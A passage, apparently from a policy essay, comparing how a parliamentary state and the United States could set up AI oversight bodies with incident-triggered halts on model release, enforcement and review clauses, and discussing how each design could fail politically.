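| Response | Minister replies within 30 days, with secret parts going to a few MPs | Head of the testing centre replies within 30 days |
| Trigger | Serious incident, or a test result above a set threshold | The same, with minimum thresholds in the statute |
| Automatic effect | 60-day halt on using or releasing the model, unless the minister publishes reasons for lifting it | 90-day wait, which the statute imposes directly on the company |
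| Enforcement | National regulator, with courts checking that ministers follow the procedure | Federal agency and state attorneys general |
| Review clause | Parliament reviews the thresholds every two years, and the old ones apply until it changes them | Emergency powers lapse after three years unless Congress renews them, but reporting duties continue |

In the parliamentary state, the halt would begin by default, as the American base closures did. A minister could end it but would have to publicly take responsibility for doing so. Committee members would stay in post until their successors took office, so a government could not disable the committee by leaving seats empty.

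The committee could still fail, as climate advice often does. A new government might lift every halt with only an explanation, and a simple majority could repeal the Act. A medium-sized country also has limited power over foreign companies. If most frontier developers were American and refused to let the committee test their models, the country could only threaten to keep them out of its market. Ministers might not carry out that threat if businesses and voters already used the companies' products.

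In the American design, the commission would only advise, because the separation of powers prevents Congress from letting a commission it controls enforce the law. The 90-day wait would begin when a company reported an incident or an approved auditor found that a model had crossed a threshold, without any official having to decide. The testing centre could tighten the thresholds but not loosen them. State attorneys general could sue a company that ignored the wait, just as Congress already lets them sue to enforce some federal consumer laws.

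Under the review clause, emergency powers lapse after three years unless Congress votes to renew them, so a president who wants to keep them has to persuade Congress. If the powers had no end date, a later president could veto their repeal. The duty to report can continue without a new vote because it gives the president little to misuse.

This design may never become law, since it needs 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has promised to veto AI legislation. If it passed, a hostile president could tell the agency to ignore violations, leave the testing centre short of staff and withhold classified findings from the commission. Congress might then let useful emergency powers lapse in an unrelated dispute. The states could keep suing, but they would see only what companies had to publish. If a model's most dangerous abilities appeared only in classified tests, a state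 might not learn of them until after an incident.
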